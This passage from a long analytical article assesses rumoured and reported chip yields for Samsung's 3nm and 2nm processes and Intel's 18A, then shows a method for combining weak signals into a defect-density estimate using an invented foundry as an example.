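A better objection is that Samsung had no product that needed 65,000 wafers. About 2,700 watch chips of 25 mm² fit on one wafer, so that many wafers would have held about 175 million chips, far more than Samsung could put in watches. The Exynos 2500 would have taken up more wafer area per chip, but DigiTimes didn't expect its high-volume production until the second half of 2024.

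The size of the loss doesn't support the rumour. Dividing $720 million by 65,000 wafers gives about $11,000 per wafer, which is plausible for a 3nm wafer, but someone could have calculated the $720 million by multiplying the rumoured number of wafers by a typical cost. The rumour is almost certainly wrong about the scale, but outsiders can't rule out a smaller accident.

### What happened to the Exynos 2500

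In June 2024, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo predicted that Qualcomm would supply the processor for every Galaxy S25 because Samsung's 3nm yield was lower than planned, according to Android Central's *The Samsung Galaxy S25 may be all Snapdragon again*. He was right about the phones, as every model used a Qualcomm chip when the S25 went on sale in early 2025.

The Korea Times reported in September 2024 that observers expected the Exynos 2500 to appear in the next summer's folding phones, the Galaxy Z Fold 7 and Flip 7. Samsung announced the chip on 23 June 2025 (Tom's Guide, *Samsung launches Exynos 2500 just ahead of Unpacked*) and used it in the Flip 7 but not the Fold 7. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2500 (3nm) Digital Floorplan Analysis* (2025) examined a die from a Flip 7. TechInsights' *Samsung Foundry Challenges Limit Exynos 2500 to Flip 7* attributes the chip's limited use to trouble at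 the foundry.

This is good evidence that the yield was too low for a flagship phone in late 2024, but it gives little support to the 20% figure, because Samsung might have made the same decision at 10% or 35%.

The launch also casts doubt on the minimum yields that the press often quotes. The Korea Times said mass production requires a yield of at least 60%, and ChosunBiz's source said Samsung needed 70% to attract major customers. Yet Samsung put the Exynos 2500 on sale after reports of 40% and 50%. A company can reasonably sell its own chip at a yield that an outside customer would refuse. If the wafer cost stays the same, each good die costs 60% less at a 50% yield than at a 20% yield. Buying processors instead was also expensive. Samsung's spending on phone processors rose 37% to 4.79 trillion won in the first quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce, and the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo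 saw the Exynos 2500 in the Flip 7 mainly as a way to cut costs.

### Why Google and Qualcomm chose TSMC

In November 2022 Samsung seemed to have plenty of customers. *Samsung to make 3 nm chips for Nvidia, Qualcomm, IBM, Baidu* (Hwang, 2022) cited people familiar with the matter who expected Samsung to supply the four companies in large quantities from as early as 2024. KED Global later added Google to the list.

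In December 2024 the South Korean outlet The Bell reported that Samsung had won no orders for its 3nm process, according to SamMobile (2024). This was a slight overstatement, since the maker of the mining chips was a customer, but none of the well-known companies had placed orders. Google moved the Tensor G5, the processor for its Pixel 10 phones, to TSMC's 3nm process and reportedly committed to TSMC for three to five years.

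Low yield probably contributed to customers leaving Samsung, but they had other reasons too. TweakTown's *TSMC wins Google and Qualcomm 3nm orders away from Samsung Foundry* cites Business Korea, which mentioned both yield and efficiency. A chip that uses too much power is unattractive in a phone even if every die works. Qualcomm had also begun moving orders to TSMC before Samsung made its first 3nm chip. PhoneArena wrote in 2022 that TSMC would make the remaining Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processors, which Samsung had been making on an older process.

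Fan reports in *Samsung squeezed* that a growing number of companies tried Samsung's advanced processes and left after failed test runs. Those companies had seen results from their own designs, so their decisions are better evidence than a rumoured percentage. But a test run can fail because of low yield, low speed or a faulty design. A local expert told the South Korean press that Samsung had lost customers' trust and would need time to regain it. If so, customers might stay away even after the yield improved.

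Rumours of low yield can also drive away customers, whose absence analysts may then take as proof of low yield. SamMobile's account of The Bell's report attributes the lack of orders to a "perception" that Samsung couldn't make millions of good chips.

Even the basic facts in this coverage can be unreliable. In mid-2025, Fan and TrendForce both relied on ChosunBiz and JoongAng Ilbo but contradicted each other. Fan wrote that Samsung had so far reserved its 3nm capacity for outside customers and that the Exynos 2500 was its first 3nm chip for its own use, while TrendForce wrote that 3nm production was still only for Samsung itself. The watch chip disproves Fan's account, and the mining chip shows that Samsung had earlier made 3nm chips for at least one outside customer.

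### The same sources on Samsung's 2nm process

The first reports on Samsung's next process, SF2, gave yields as low as those first reported for 3nm. In November 2024, Gizchina's *Samsung to Scrap Exynos 2600 Due to Manufacturing Challenges* put SF2's yield at 10% to 20% and repeated a rumour that Samsung might cancel its first 2nm phone processor. Sohail (2024), in *Samsung Reportedly Scrambling To Boost 3nm GAA Chip Yields*, gives the same range and says the low yield had forced Samsung to withdraw staff from its unfinished plant in Taylor, Texas. Reporters had used 10% to 20% for early 3nm in 2022 and for 3nm again in 2024. Samsung's new processes may all have started in that range, or reporters may have repeated it out of habit.

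The reported yield then rose quickly. In February 2025, The Bell reported a yield of about 30% for a trial run of the Exynos 2600, according to SamMobile (2025). In April, an unnamed insider told the newspaper Asia Economy that the yield was "much better than previously known", according to TechPowerUp. By November, the Chosun Daily estimated 55% to 60%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025).

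Samsung went ahead with the chip, and TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) examined one taken from a Galaxy S26+. The new processor therefore reached the main Galaxy S phones, unlike the Exynos 2500. This supports the claim that 2nm was going better than 3nm had at the same stage, though Samsung may also have used the chip to pay Qualcomm less.

In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* still put the 2nm yield near 55%. If both figures describe the same chip, the yield did not improve in nine months of production. But the later figure might be an old one that was still circulating, or it might describe a larger die. TrendForce's list of 2nm customers includes Canaan, a Chinese company that orders mining chips, so the confusion over small dies could easily happen again.

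#### Tesla's order

Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for Samsung to make its AI6 chip in Taylor. The contract runs until 2033, so it depended more on future yields than on the 30% reported that February. If the 55% to 60% refers to a 100 mm² phone processor, a hypothetical 400 mm² AI chip at the same defect density would yield only 9% to 13% under the Poisson model, before any harvesting. Samsung would need to improve the process a lot, or Tesla would need a chip that is smaller or tolerates more defects.

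The AI6 has reportedly slipped by about six months because of a delayed engineering run on Samsung's 2nm line, which pushes volume production towards late 2027. Delays were the earliest warning in past yield crises, but an engineering run can be late for other reasons. Samsung's Taylor fab has not reached mass production, and the company aimed to begin trial production there by the end of 2026. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, considers the fab's output critical for Tesla's earlier AI5 chip and for possible orders from Broadcom.

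#### Full factories and new customers

*Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry might approach full utilisation in the second half of 2026. Utilisation measures how busy the equipment is, so it includes wafers full of bad dies, and it also covers older processes. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the foundry's financial recovery to the logic dies at the base of HBM4 memory stacks, which don't indicate the yield of a 2nm phone chip.

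TSMC's capacity shortage is an important reason for the new interest in Samsung. In June 2026 The Information reported that Google was discussing part of its next AI processor, code-named Icefish, with Samsung. 박 (2026), in *TSMC만으론 부족했나…구글, 삼성전자 2나노 검토說*, identifies the part as the I/O die, which moves data in and out of the processor. Wang (2026), in *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows*, reports that a month later Samsung was considering paying another company to do some of the design work because its own engineers were overloaded. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Samsung also has orders from, or is in talks with, Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese carmaker BYD.

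Qualcomm was also talking to Samsung again. In September the two companies had still not settled price, yield or process tuning, according to Wang (2026), *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist*.

Amazon and Google joined the list of possible customers for server processors in late November. *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (TecStudio, 2026) names Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3, but expects volume orders only from 2028. *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) treats yield as the main obstacle. Companies that can't get enough wafers from TSMC might accept a lower yield from Samsung, especially at a lower price. Their interest shows they think 2nm could become good enough, but signed orders for large dies would be much stronger evidence.

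### Which claims hold up?

In the table below, "untestable" means that the public events would probably have looked the same if the claim had been wrong.

| Claim | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SF3E yielded 50–60% on mining chips | Untestable | The chips were on sale, but nobody outside knows how many wafers Samsung used |
| The Exynos 2500's yield was too low for the Galaxy S25 | Supported | Samsung bought Qualcomm chips for every S25 and used its own chip months later |
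| That yield was about 20% in mid-2024 | Untestable | Several nearby figures would have led to the same decision |
| Samsung scrapped 2,500 lots of SF3 wafers | Contradicted in scale | No known SF3 product needed that many wafers |
| Nvidia, Qualcomm, IBM and Baidu would receive 3nm chips in volume from 2024 | Contradicted | The orders did not appear |
| SF3 had "stable" yield in July 2024 | Untestable | Samsung named no number |
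| 3nm was stuck at 50% in 2025 | Untestable | The report named no version, so 50% could mean no progress or a large improvement |
| Samsung would cancel the Exynos 2600 | Contradicted | The chip went into the Galaxy S26+ |
| 2nm reached 55–60% by November 2025 | Untestable | The Exynos 2600 shipped, which fits this range but also fits lower yields |

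## How accurate were outside claims about Intel 18A?

In July 2025 the investment bank KeyBanc Capital Markets told clients that Intel's 18A process had a yield of 55%. A few weeks later, Reuters reported that only about 10% of the Panther Lake laptop chips made on 18A met Intel's specifications. Intel disputed the Reuters figure but refused to give its own until November 2026, when its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the yield was 70%. By then outside estimates had ranged from 5% to 85%.

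The table lists the main claims, which come from KeyBanc, Reuters, the New York Times, the bank Morgan Stanley, BlueFin Research Partners and Intel itself.

| Date | Source | Claim | Die and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Reuters | Broadcom found 18A unready for high volume | Broadcom's test wafers; no yield given |
| September 2024 | Intel | Fewer than 0.4 defects per cm² | Not stated |
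| December 2024 | New York Times | Less than 10% | Chips without flaws; die not stated |
| Spring 2025 | KeyBanc | 50% | Not stated |
| July 2025 | KeyBanc | 55% | Not stated |
| August 2025 | Reuters | About 5% in late 2024, about 10% by summer 2025 | Panther Lake, to Intel's specifications |
| January 2026 | KeyBanc | Over 60% | Not stated |
| Spring 2026 | KeyBanc | 65% | Not stated |
| About May 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 50% | Not stated |
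| July 2026 | KeyBanc | 85% | Not stated |
| July 2026 | BlueFin | Wafer-to-wafer variation fixed | No yield given |
| November 2026 | Tan | 70% | Not stated |

Only the August 2025 Reuters report named both a product and the standard its chips had to meet.

### Broadcom's wafers and Intel's defect density

Broadcom, which designs networking and AI chips, was one of the first outside companies known to have tried 18A. *Intel manufacturing business suffers setback as Broadcom tests disappoint, sources say* (Cherney, 2024) cites three people familiar with the tests. They said Broadcom received its wafers in August 2024, and its engineers and executives judged the process not yet viable for high-volume production. Broadcom said it had not finished its evaluation. Intel said 18A was "healthy and yielding well".

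Intel also published a figure in *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*, where Sell wrote that defect density was "already at D0 <0.40" and gave this as a reason for moving engineers off 20A, the process that was supposed to come first. The figure has no unit, but analysts have taken it to mean defects per square centimetre. Irrational Analysis notes that Intel released it on the same day as the Reuters story, and suspects that Intel was counting on investors not to know about parametric yield.

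Intel and Broadcom could both have been right. At 0.4 defects per cm², an 800 mm² AI chip would yield only about 9%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger fires back at recent stories about 18A's poor yields*. Reuters didn't report the size of Broadcom's test dies, but Broadcom is known for very large AI chips, so it could reasonably have rejected a process that was good enough for Intel's small laptop tiles.

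Broadcom's results may also have been weak evidence about the finished process. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so wafers that came back in August probably started in about May. Intel didn't release version 1.0 of its design kit, the rules and models that chip designers need, until July. Irrational Analysis says Broadcom used version 0.7. If the models in that version were inaccurate, the test chips could have run too slowly even if the wafers had few defects.

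Tom's Hardware compared Intel's figure with TSMC's 7nm and 5nm processes, which had about 0.33 defects per cm² three quarters before mass production, and assumed that 18A was at the same stage. But 18A entered mass production in late 2025, according to TrendForce's *Intel Pulls Forward 14A Timeline by One Year, Targeting 2028 Mass Production* (2026), so in September 2024 mass production was four or five quarters away. TSMC's processes probably had more defects that far ahead, so Intel's figure was better than the comparison suggests, provided it was typical of 18A wafers.

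The number may not have been typical. When an analyst asked about it in December 2024, Intel's manufacturing head, Naga Chandrasekaran, called it "a point in time" and included defect density among the remaining challenges, according to the transcript in Alacra Store's *Intel Corp at UBS Global Technology and AI Conference*.

### Can a 10% yield and 0.4 defects per cm² both be right?

CTech's *Intel’s ‘Hail Mary’ manufacturing push meets harsh reality* carries the August 2025 Reuters report, which relies mainly on two people briefed on Intel's test data since late 2024. They said around 5% of Panther Lake chips met Intel's specifications at that time, and one said the share had risen to around 10% by summer 2025. David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, told Reuters that "yields are better than that".

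The New York Times had published a figure similar to Reuters' 5% in December 2024, though the two newsrooms may have spoken to the same people. A reader's comment under Irrational Analysis's article quotes the newspaper's source as saying that less than 10% of Intel's 18A chips came out without flaws, compared with 30% of TSMC's 2nm chips. That week a Taiwanese newspaper put TSMC's 2nm yield above 60%, so the New York Times' source was probably referring to a larger die or a stricter test.

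Many readers thought Intel's defect density disproved the Reuters story. HotHardware's *Intel's Alleged 18A Chip Manufacturing Struggles* estimates that Panther Lake's largest die measures about 115 mm². At 0.4 defects per cm², the Poisson model gives a die of that size a yield of about 63%. For the total yield to be 10%, only 16% of those dies could survive all other losses (10 / 63). For Reuters' earlier figure of 5%, only 8% could.

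Losses on that scale are severe but possible. If systematic problems left 60% of the dies working, 30% of those met the speed and power limits, and 90% of the remainder survived packaging, 16% would be left. HotHardware considers packaging the most likely cause, because Panther Lake joins several tiles in one package. But packaging alone would have had to ruin 84% of the good dies, and Intel had already sold other processors that combine several tiles.

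The Reuters report suggests that many dies worked but missed some performance targets. One source cautioned that Intel could claim a higher yield if it counted those chips. Zinsner may have been counting them when he disputed the figure.

Reuters' sources also said that Panther Lake had about three times too many defects for high-volume production by industry standards. They didn't say what the standard was. The table uses the Poisson model and a 115 mm² die to show what their remark would mean under different standards.

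| Assumed standard (defects per cm²) | Three times the standard | Yield after random defects | Share that other losses must leave to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 71% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 18% | 56% |

TSMC's 5nm process had about 0.1 defects per cm² in volume production. If Reuters' sources meant a standard like that, their remark is consistent with Intel's figure of less than 0.4, and most of the failures must have had another cause. If they meant a standard of 0.4 or 0.5, Panther Lake had far more defects than Intel had claimed for 18A a year earlier.

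Intel probably had both excess defects and slow dies. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) reports that both functional and parametric yields were low and unpredictable when Tan became chief executive in early 2025. A low functional yield on such a small die is hard to explain with 0.4 defects per cm² unless systematic losses were also large. So the 10% and 0.4 figures can both be true, but 0.4 was a poor guide to how many Panther Lake chips Intel could sell.

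### What does "7% a month" mean?

On Intel's January 2026 earnings call, Tan said he was seeing "7%, 8% yield improvement per month". According to Converge Digest, he has called that rate an industry best-practice target. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) reports that he was still giving the same rate in May.

Tan didn't say what his percentage was a percentage of. The table applies several possible interpretations to the 15 months between the Reuters report in August 2025 and Tan's 70% figure in November 2026.

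| Reading | Yield in August 2025 | Yield in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer grow by 7% a month | 10% | 28% |
| Good dies per wafer grow by 8% a month | 10% | 32% |
| Yield rises by 7 percentage points a month | 10% | 115%, which is impossible |
| The share of bad dies falls by 7% a month | 10% | 70% |
| Good dies per wafer grow by 7% a month | 25% | 70% |

The most natural reading is that the number of good dies grows by 7% each month. For yield to rise from 10% to 70%, that number would have had to grow by about 14% a month, twice as fast as Tan said. Reuters' 10% and Tan's 70% therefore can't both be consistent with 7% monthly growth.

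The two figures match almost perfectly if the 7% is a fall in bad dies, but few people would call that a 7% yield improvement. A poster who appears to know Intel's internal data also contradicts this reading in *Morgan Stanley reports Intel 18A yield at 50%*, a SemiWiki forum thread opened by Chen. The poster wrote that Intel got about 2.25 times as many good dies per wafer in May 2026 as in May 2025, which is a 7% increase compounded twelve times. They said Intel measures this on the Panther Lake processor tile at wafer sort, before packaging losses and before it sorts chips by speed.

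If that is right, a 70% yield in November 2026 implies about 25% in August 2025. Reuters' 10% could still be correct for the same wafers if only 40% of the dies that passed wafer sort met every performance target. Zinsner would also have been honest in saying that yields were better than Reuters reported.

Morgan Stanley's 50% fits this curve well. A yield of 50% in May 2026, growing at 7% a month, would reach 75% by November, a little above Tan's figure. The contributor also denied that the yield had reached 70% to 80% in May. But Morgan Stanley's figure is weak evidence on its own, because Chen quotes a summary of a social media post about the bank's report, and the summary doesn't specify the die or the test.

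The curve depends on an anonymous forum post and on the assumption that Tan's 70% also refers to Panther Lake at wafer sort. It still accounts for more of the claims than any other simple explanation, though KeyBanc's claims are the main exceptions.

### Why were KeyBanc's figures so high?

KeyBanc's notes compared Intel with its two main rivals, which made them easy for news sites to summarise.

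| Date | Intel 18A | TSMC N2 | Samsung SF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 65% | About 40% |
| January 2026 | Over 60% | 70–80% at launch | Less than 40% |
| July 2026 | 85% | 90% | 50–60% |

The first row comes from Fudzilla's *Intel's 18A node edges ahead of Samsung chip yields* (2025). The second comes from a quotation in *KeyBanc's TSMC/Intel/Samsung yield benchmark (1/13/2026)* (Chen, 2026). The third comes from TrendForce's *Intel Might Build Up to 90% of Nova Lake Compute Tiles* (2026), which relays Wccftech's account. That account doesn't make clear whether the figures for TSMC and Samsung were KeyBanc's own.

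Such a ranking means little unless all three figures come from similar tests on dies of similar size. If the January figures were 60% for a 115 mm² Intel tile and 75% for a 50 mm² TSMC chip, the Poisson model would give Intel 0.44 defects per cm² and TSMC 0.58, so Intel's process would be cleaner despite its lower yield. A forum reader asked whether the January yields came from wafer probing or later tests, but got no answer in the thread.

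News sites also changed the figures slightly. The Daily Upside reported the January comparison as 60%, 80% and 40%, dropping "over", "less than" and the lower end of TSMC's range. In July, Wccftech described 18A as improving to "as high as 85%", while HotHardware's *Intel May Ditch TSMC For Its Own Foundry* gave approximately 85% and Barchart gave above 85%. "As high as" could describe Intel's best wafers, while "above" sounds like a minimum.

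KeyBanc's estimates also rose at an odd pace. They went from 55% in July 2025 to 65% in the spring of 2026, or about 2% a month, then jumped to 85% in one quarter, or about 9% a month. Tan gave a monthly rate of 7% to 8% in both January and May. At 7% a month, a yield of 55% would have passed 100% in nine months. If the forum contributor is right that the rate held for the whole year to May 2026, KeyBanc's 55% must have either come from a different measure or been too high.

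The biggest conflict is between KeyBanc's estimate and Tan's own figure. KeyBanc put the yield at 85% in July, but four months later Tan said it was "now at 70%", according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). The yield probably hadn't fallen, because Tan had reported an improvement in October. He was also announcing a new customer, so he had good reason to quote the highest figure he could defend.

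There are several ways to reconcile the two:

- KeyBanc's 85% could be the functional yield and Tan's 70% the share of chips that also meet the speed and power limits. About 82% of the working dies would then have to meet those limits.
- KeyBanc could have meant a smaller die. If the 70% refers to a 115 mm² die and random defects cause every failure, a die of 52 mm² would yield 85%.
- KeyBanc could have heard about Intel's best wafers, while Tan gave an average.

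The first explanation works only if Tan used a strict measure of yield. 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether he meant functional yield, parametric yield or the share of chips Intel could sell, and that the industry would usually assume functional yield. If he did mean functional yield, the share Intel could sell at full specification was below 70%, which makes KeyBanc's 85% even harder to explain.

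A functional yield of 70% would also be hard to reconcile with Intel's earlier claims. On a 115 mm² die, it implies 0.31 defects per cm² under the Poisson model. Intel claimed less than 0.40 in September 2024, which would have given a yield of at least 63% on the same die. Two years of work, including a reported all-time low in defect density in 2025, would then have added at most about seven points, which would be strange. Most likely, either the early figure didn't represent Panther Lake, or the 70% includes losses that defect density doesn't measure.

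Intel's cost figures don't settle the matter. Zinsner said in July 2026 that the main version of Panther Lake cost about half as much to make as in January. KeyBanc's rise in yield from 60% to 85% would halve the cost of the 18A tile if wafers also became 29% cheaper. Yield growth of 7% a month for six months would do so if wafers became 25% cheaper. Both are plausible. But Intel also expected Panther Lake's margin to rise above the company average as yields improved, so it was presumably still below average in July. If the true yield was 85%, few dies were bad, and the low margin would have been due mostly to the cost of the wafers.

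Other brokers disagreed with KeyBanc about 18A's yield. In April 2026, when KeyBanc's estimate was about 65%, Bank of America mentioned "still-low 18A product yields", according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of America raises Intel stock price target after earnings*. Each bank's view of the yield matched its view of Intel's shares, which Bank of America was advising clients to sell and KeyBanc expected to rise.

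### Did BlueFin's report support KeyBanc?

In July 2026 BlueFin told its clients that Intel had resolved 18A's wafer-to-wafer yield problem. Zinsner had confirmed the problem at a conference in March, saying that "some wafers are yielding a lot less and some are yielding a lot more", though he added that Intel was making good progress.

Fixing the variation between wafers could have caused the jump KeyBanc reported. Suppose half the wafers yielded 85% and the other half 45%, for an average of 65%. Raising the worse half to 85% would bring the average to 85%. But bringing every wafer to 65% would also make the process more consistent, and the average wouldn't change. BlueFin gave no yield, so its note fits either result.

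The two firms may not have been independent of each other either. BlueFin said Intel was ramping to 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at each of two sites, and KeyBanc gave a total of about 30,000. Tom's Hardware treats a social media account called @Alex_Intel_ as confirmation of the capacity figure, but HotHardware names the same account as one of two that posted KeyBanc's note. The matching numbers may come from one source.

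### Panther Lake's launch and output

According to CTech, Intel presented Panther Lake in 2025 and said a new fab in Arizona was making it. The Verge Today (2025) reports that Intel planned to launch only one version that year and the others in 2026, and that Zinsner hinted the chip would be "pretty expensive" at first. Tom's Hardware adds that Intel began low-volume production at a development fab in Oregon while it prepared the Arizona fab.

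Even a 10% yield might have given Intel enough processors for a small but expensive launch of one version. About 550 dies of 115 mm² fit on a wafer, so 5,000 wafers would supply 275,000 processors at that yield. Some commentators thought the start of production ruled out a yield that low, and Zuhair called such figures impossible because Intel had decided to increase production.

Reuters' sources said that without a huge improvement in yield, Intel might have to sell some Panther Lake chips at a lower margin or at a loss. They didn't predict that Intel would cancel the chip. In the same report, Zinsner said he didn't expect Panther Lake to improve Intel's margins even at the yields planned for the end of 2025. The limited launch and high early costs fit the sources' account much better than they fit KeyBanc's July 2025 forecast that the yield could reach 70% by the fourth quarter. In a January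 note, KeyBanc itself estimated the yield at only a little above 60%.

Output is also an unreliable guide to yields, because it depends on the fab's speed and on how many wafers it starts. A contributor to Chen's Morgan Stanley thread quotes Zinsner as saying in March 2026 that Intel had given up some speed in the fab to get yields onto a steady path, and could now work on regaining it. Output could therefore have been disappointing while yields were improving. 18A output rose strongly in the second quarter, but this isn't clear evidence of better yields either, because the factories were also starting more wafers, according to Intel (2026).

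At the reported capacity of 30,000 wafers a month, the difference between a 50% and an 85% yield would be almost six million Panther Lake tiles a month. Even a gap that large would be hard for an outsider to see in sales figures, because Intel also uses 18A for its Clearwater Forest server chips and Wildcat Lake laptop chips, and hasn't published how it divides the wafers.

### The first outside customer

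Tan announced at a conference in Austin on 18 November 2026 that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, reports that Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, later specified that the deal was for 18A-P, an improved version of the process that entered risk production in June. Intel named neither the customer nor the size of the order. It also didn't explain why it called this customer the first when the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would use 18A-P.

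The customer has probably seen defect and test data that the public hasn't, so its decision is a good sign. But it signed for a later version of the process and for chips that Intel may not make in volume for some time. It must expect the yield to be good enough by then. An outsider can't infer from that a yield of 70% in November, especially without knowing the die size.

Yields were still low when Tan took over in early 2025, which supports the main point of the Reuters story about Broadcom, that 18A wasn't ready for high-volume production in 2024. Less than two weeks after that story, Intel and Amazon Web Services announced that Intel would make an AI chip for Amazon on 18A. This doesn't necessarily contradict the story, because companies can announce such a plan long before a process is ready, and Tan didn't count Amazon when he announced his first 18A customer two years later. Low yield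 was one of several obstacles to winning customers. Chandrasekaran acknowledged in December 2024 that Intel had made some of the decisions about 18A before it had foundry customers to consult, and that the process suited computing chips better than phone chips. Tan also considered keeping 18A for Intel's own products.

KeyBanc had claimed in July that Intel had won foundry business from AMD, Nvidia, Marvell, Microsoft, Micron and OpenAI, in addition to Apple. HotHardware described the Apple deal as confirmed, but Stan wrote in November that neither Intel nor Apple had confirmed one. On the day of Tan's remarks, Microsoft announced an agreement with Intel covering packaging for Microsoft's own chips and a supply of Xeon processors, but Rojas mentions no 18A wafers. KeyBanc may have been counting packaging deals or orders for the later 14A process. Otherwise, it is hard to see why Tan called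 an unnamed company his first 18A customer four months later, although he had also left out the Amazon and Socionext deals.

### Level, direction and timing

Every source that gave more than one yield for 18A said it was rising. They were almost certainly right, but they deserve little credit, because the yield of a new process nearly always rises. The level and timing that a source gave are better tests of what the source knew.

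| Source | Level | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters on Broadcom | Gave none | Gave none | Right that 18A wasn't ready for high volume in 2024 |
| Intel's defect density | Possibly true, but a poor guide to Panther Lake | Gave only one figure | Panther Lake launched in 2025 as promised, in limited form |
| Reuters on Panther Lake | Plausible under a strict test | Right | Right to doubt that an early launch would be profitable |
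| KeyBanc | Probably too high, unless it used a looser test or a smaller die | Right | Wrong about 70% by the end of 2025, even by its own later figures |
| Morgan Stanley | Plausible: close to the level implied by Tan's 70% and 7% a month | Gave only one figure | Made no forecast |
| BlueFin | Gave none | Fits Intel's remarks about variation | Unconfirmed |
| Tan | The only official yield, but without a test | Right | Largely right that customers would commit in the second half of 2026 |

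## How can several weak signals be combined into one estimate?

No single claim settled the yield of Intel's 18A. Outsiders usually have several weak clues that point to different numbers. One way to combine them is to convert each clue into a defect density for the same month, give it a range, and average the results, with more weight on narrower ranges. The example below uses an invented foundry called Tarn, which started mass production on its newest process in January.

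### Choosing the target

The outsider first has to define exactly what to estimate. Here the target is the average yield in July of a 1 cm² phone processor, counting only dies that pass wafer sort and meet the customer's limits on speed and power, and excluding harvested dies.

The clues come from dies of different sizes, so the outsider first estimates the defect density, D0, and works out the yield at the end.

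### Starting from earlier processes

Before looking at any evidence about Tarn, the outsider needs a prior, a range of plausible values based on how earlier processes did at the same age. TSMC's 7nm process had about 0.33 defects per cm² three quarters before mass production and, according to Cutress, 0.09 three quarters after it. That fall of about 20% per quarter implies roughly 0.11 defects per cm² two quarters after mass production began, which is Tarn's age in July.

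Tarn will probably do worse, because TSMC is the most successful foundry and can choose which results to publish. At the other extreme, the 20% yield reported for Samsung's Exynos 2500 implied about 1.6 defects per cm². A reasonable prior might have a median of 0.25 defects per cm² and a 90% chance that the true value lies between 0.08 and 0.79. Under this prior, Tarn has about a one in six chance of being above 0.5. Cutress considers anything below that level usually good.

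### Converting the signals

Suppose the outsider has three clues about Tarn:

- A conference paper reported an average yield of 90% in January for a test chip of 0.25 cm². Under the Poisson model, that implies 0.42 defects per cm². Two quarters of improvement at 20% each bring it down to 0.27 by July.
- Shops stock 31 fifteen-core versions of a Tarn-made processor for every 100 sixteen-core ones, and each core covers 0.1 cm². The formula for core counts gives 0.19. Those dies left the fab about a quarter earlier, so the July figure is 0.15.
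- A newspaper cites an unnamed source who puts the phone processor's yield at 55% in July. If 85% of working dies meet the speed and power limits, about 65% of all dies work, which implies 0.44.

Each conversion can be wrong. The test chip may be mostly memory, Tarn may be improving faster or slower than TSMC did, and its customer may be switching off good cores. D0 here also includes systematic losses. The 90% ranges must be wide enough to cover all of this, and a leak that scores badly on access or motive should get a wider range.

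### Weighting the signals

The outsider converts each range into a standard deviation, σ, of the natural logarithm of D0:

σ = ln(top of range / bottom of range) / 3.29

The 3.29 is there because a 90% range of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Each signal then gets a weight, or precision, of w = 1/σ², and the combined estimate is:

ln D0 = Σ(w × ln D) / Σw, with σ = 1/√(Σw)

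D is the defect density from one signal, and Σ is the sum over all the signals and the prior. Logarithms suit this problem because a defect density can't be negative and because outsiders are more likely to be wrong by a factor of two than by a fixed amount. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates AI chip production, made a similar choice for the prices of AMD's and Google's chips in January 2026, but found that it barely changed the results.

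| Evidence | D0 in July | 90% range | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.08–0.79 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Test chip | 0.27 | 0.12–0.61 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Versions on sale | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper | 0.44 | 0.16–1.18 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Combined | 0.26 | 0.16–0.42 | 0.29 | 11.6 |

The combined range is much narrower than any of the ranges that went into it. The prior had little influence. Without it, the estimate would still be 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.45. The prior matters more when there is only one signal. With the newspaper report alone, it would pull the estimate from 0.44 down to 0.35.

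A weakness of the formula is that the width of the combined range doesn't depend on how much the signals disagree. If the newspaper's figure had implied 4 defects per cm² instead of 0.44, the formula would have given an equally narrow range around a different number. When two signals are that far apart, the outsider should stop and check whether they describe the same die and the same test.

Agreement among experts doesn't prove that their estimates are accurate. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels in which a total of 698 experts estimated quantities whose true values were known or later became known. How closely a panel's experts agreed did not predict how well the panel performed.

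### When two reports share a source

A second newspaper now reports that Tarn's phone processor yields 55%. If the newspaper has its own source, the outsider should add its report as a fourth signal. If it got the number from the first newspaper's source, the report adds almost nothing, and counting it separately distorts the estimate.

| How the outsider counts the 55% figure | Estimated D0 | 90% range |
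|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.26 | 0.16–0.42 |
| Twice, as if independent | 0.29 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Six times, as if independent | 0.35 | 0.25–0.48 |

The last row is plausible because at least six outlets published Brett Simpson's 55% estimate for TSMC's N3. Counting six copies as separate estimates narrows the range and moves it towards the repeated figure. The original estimate of 0.26 is then barely inside the range.

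Reports can also be partly independent, for example when two analysts hear the same rumour but adjust it using their own contacts. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If k sources are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation, they are worth only n independent sources:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

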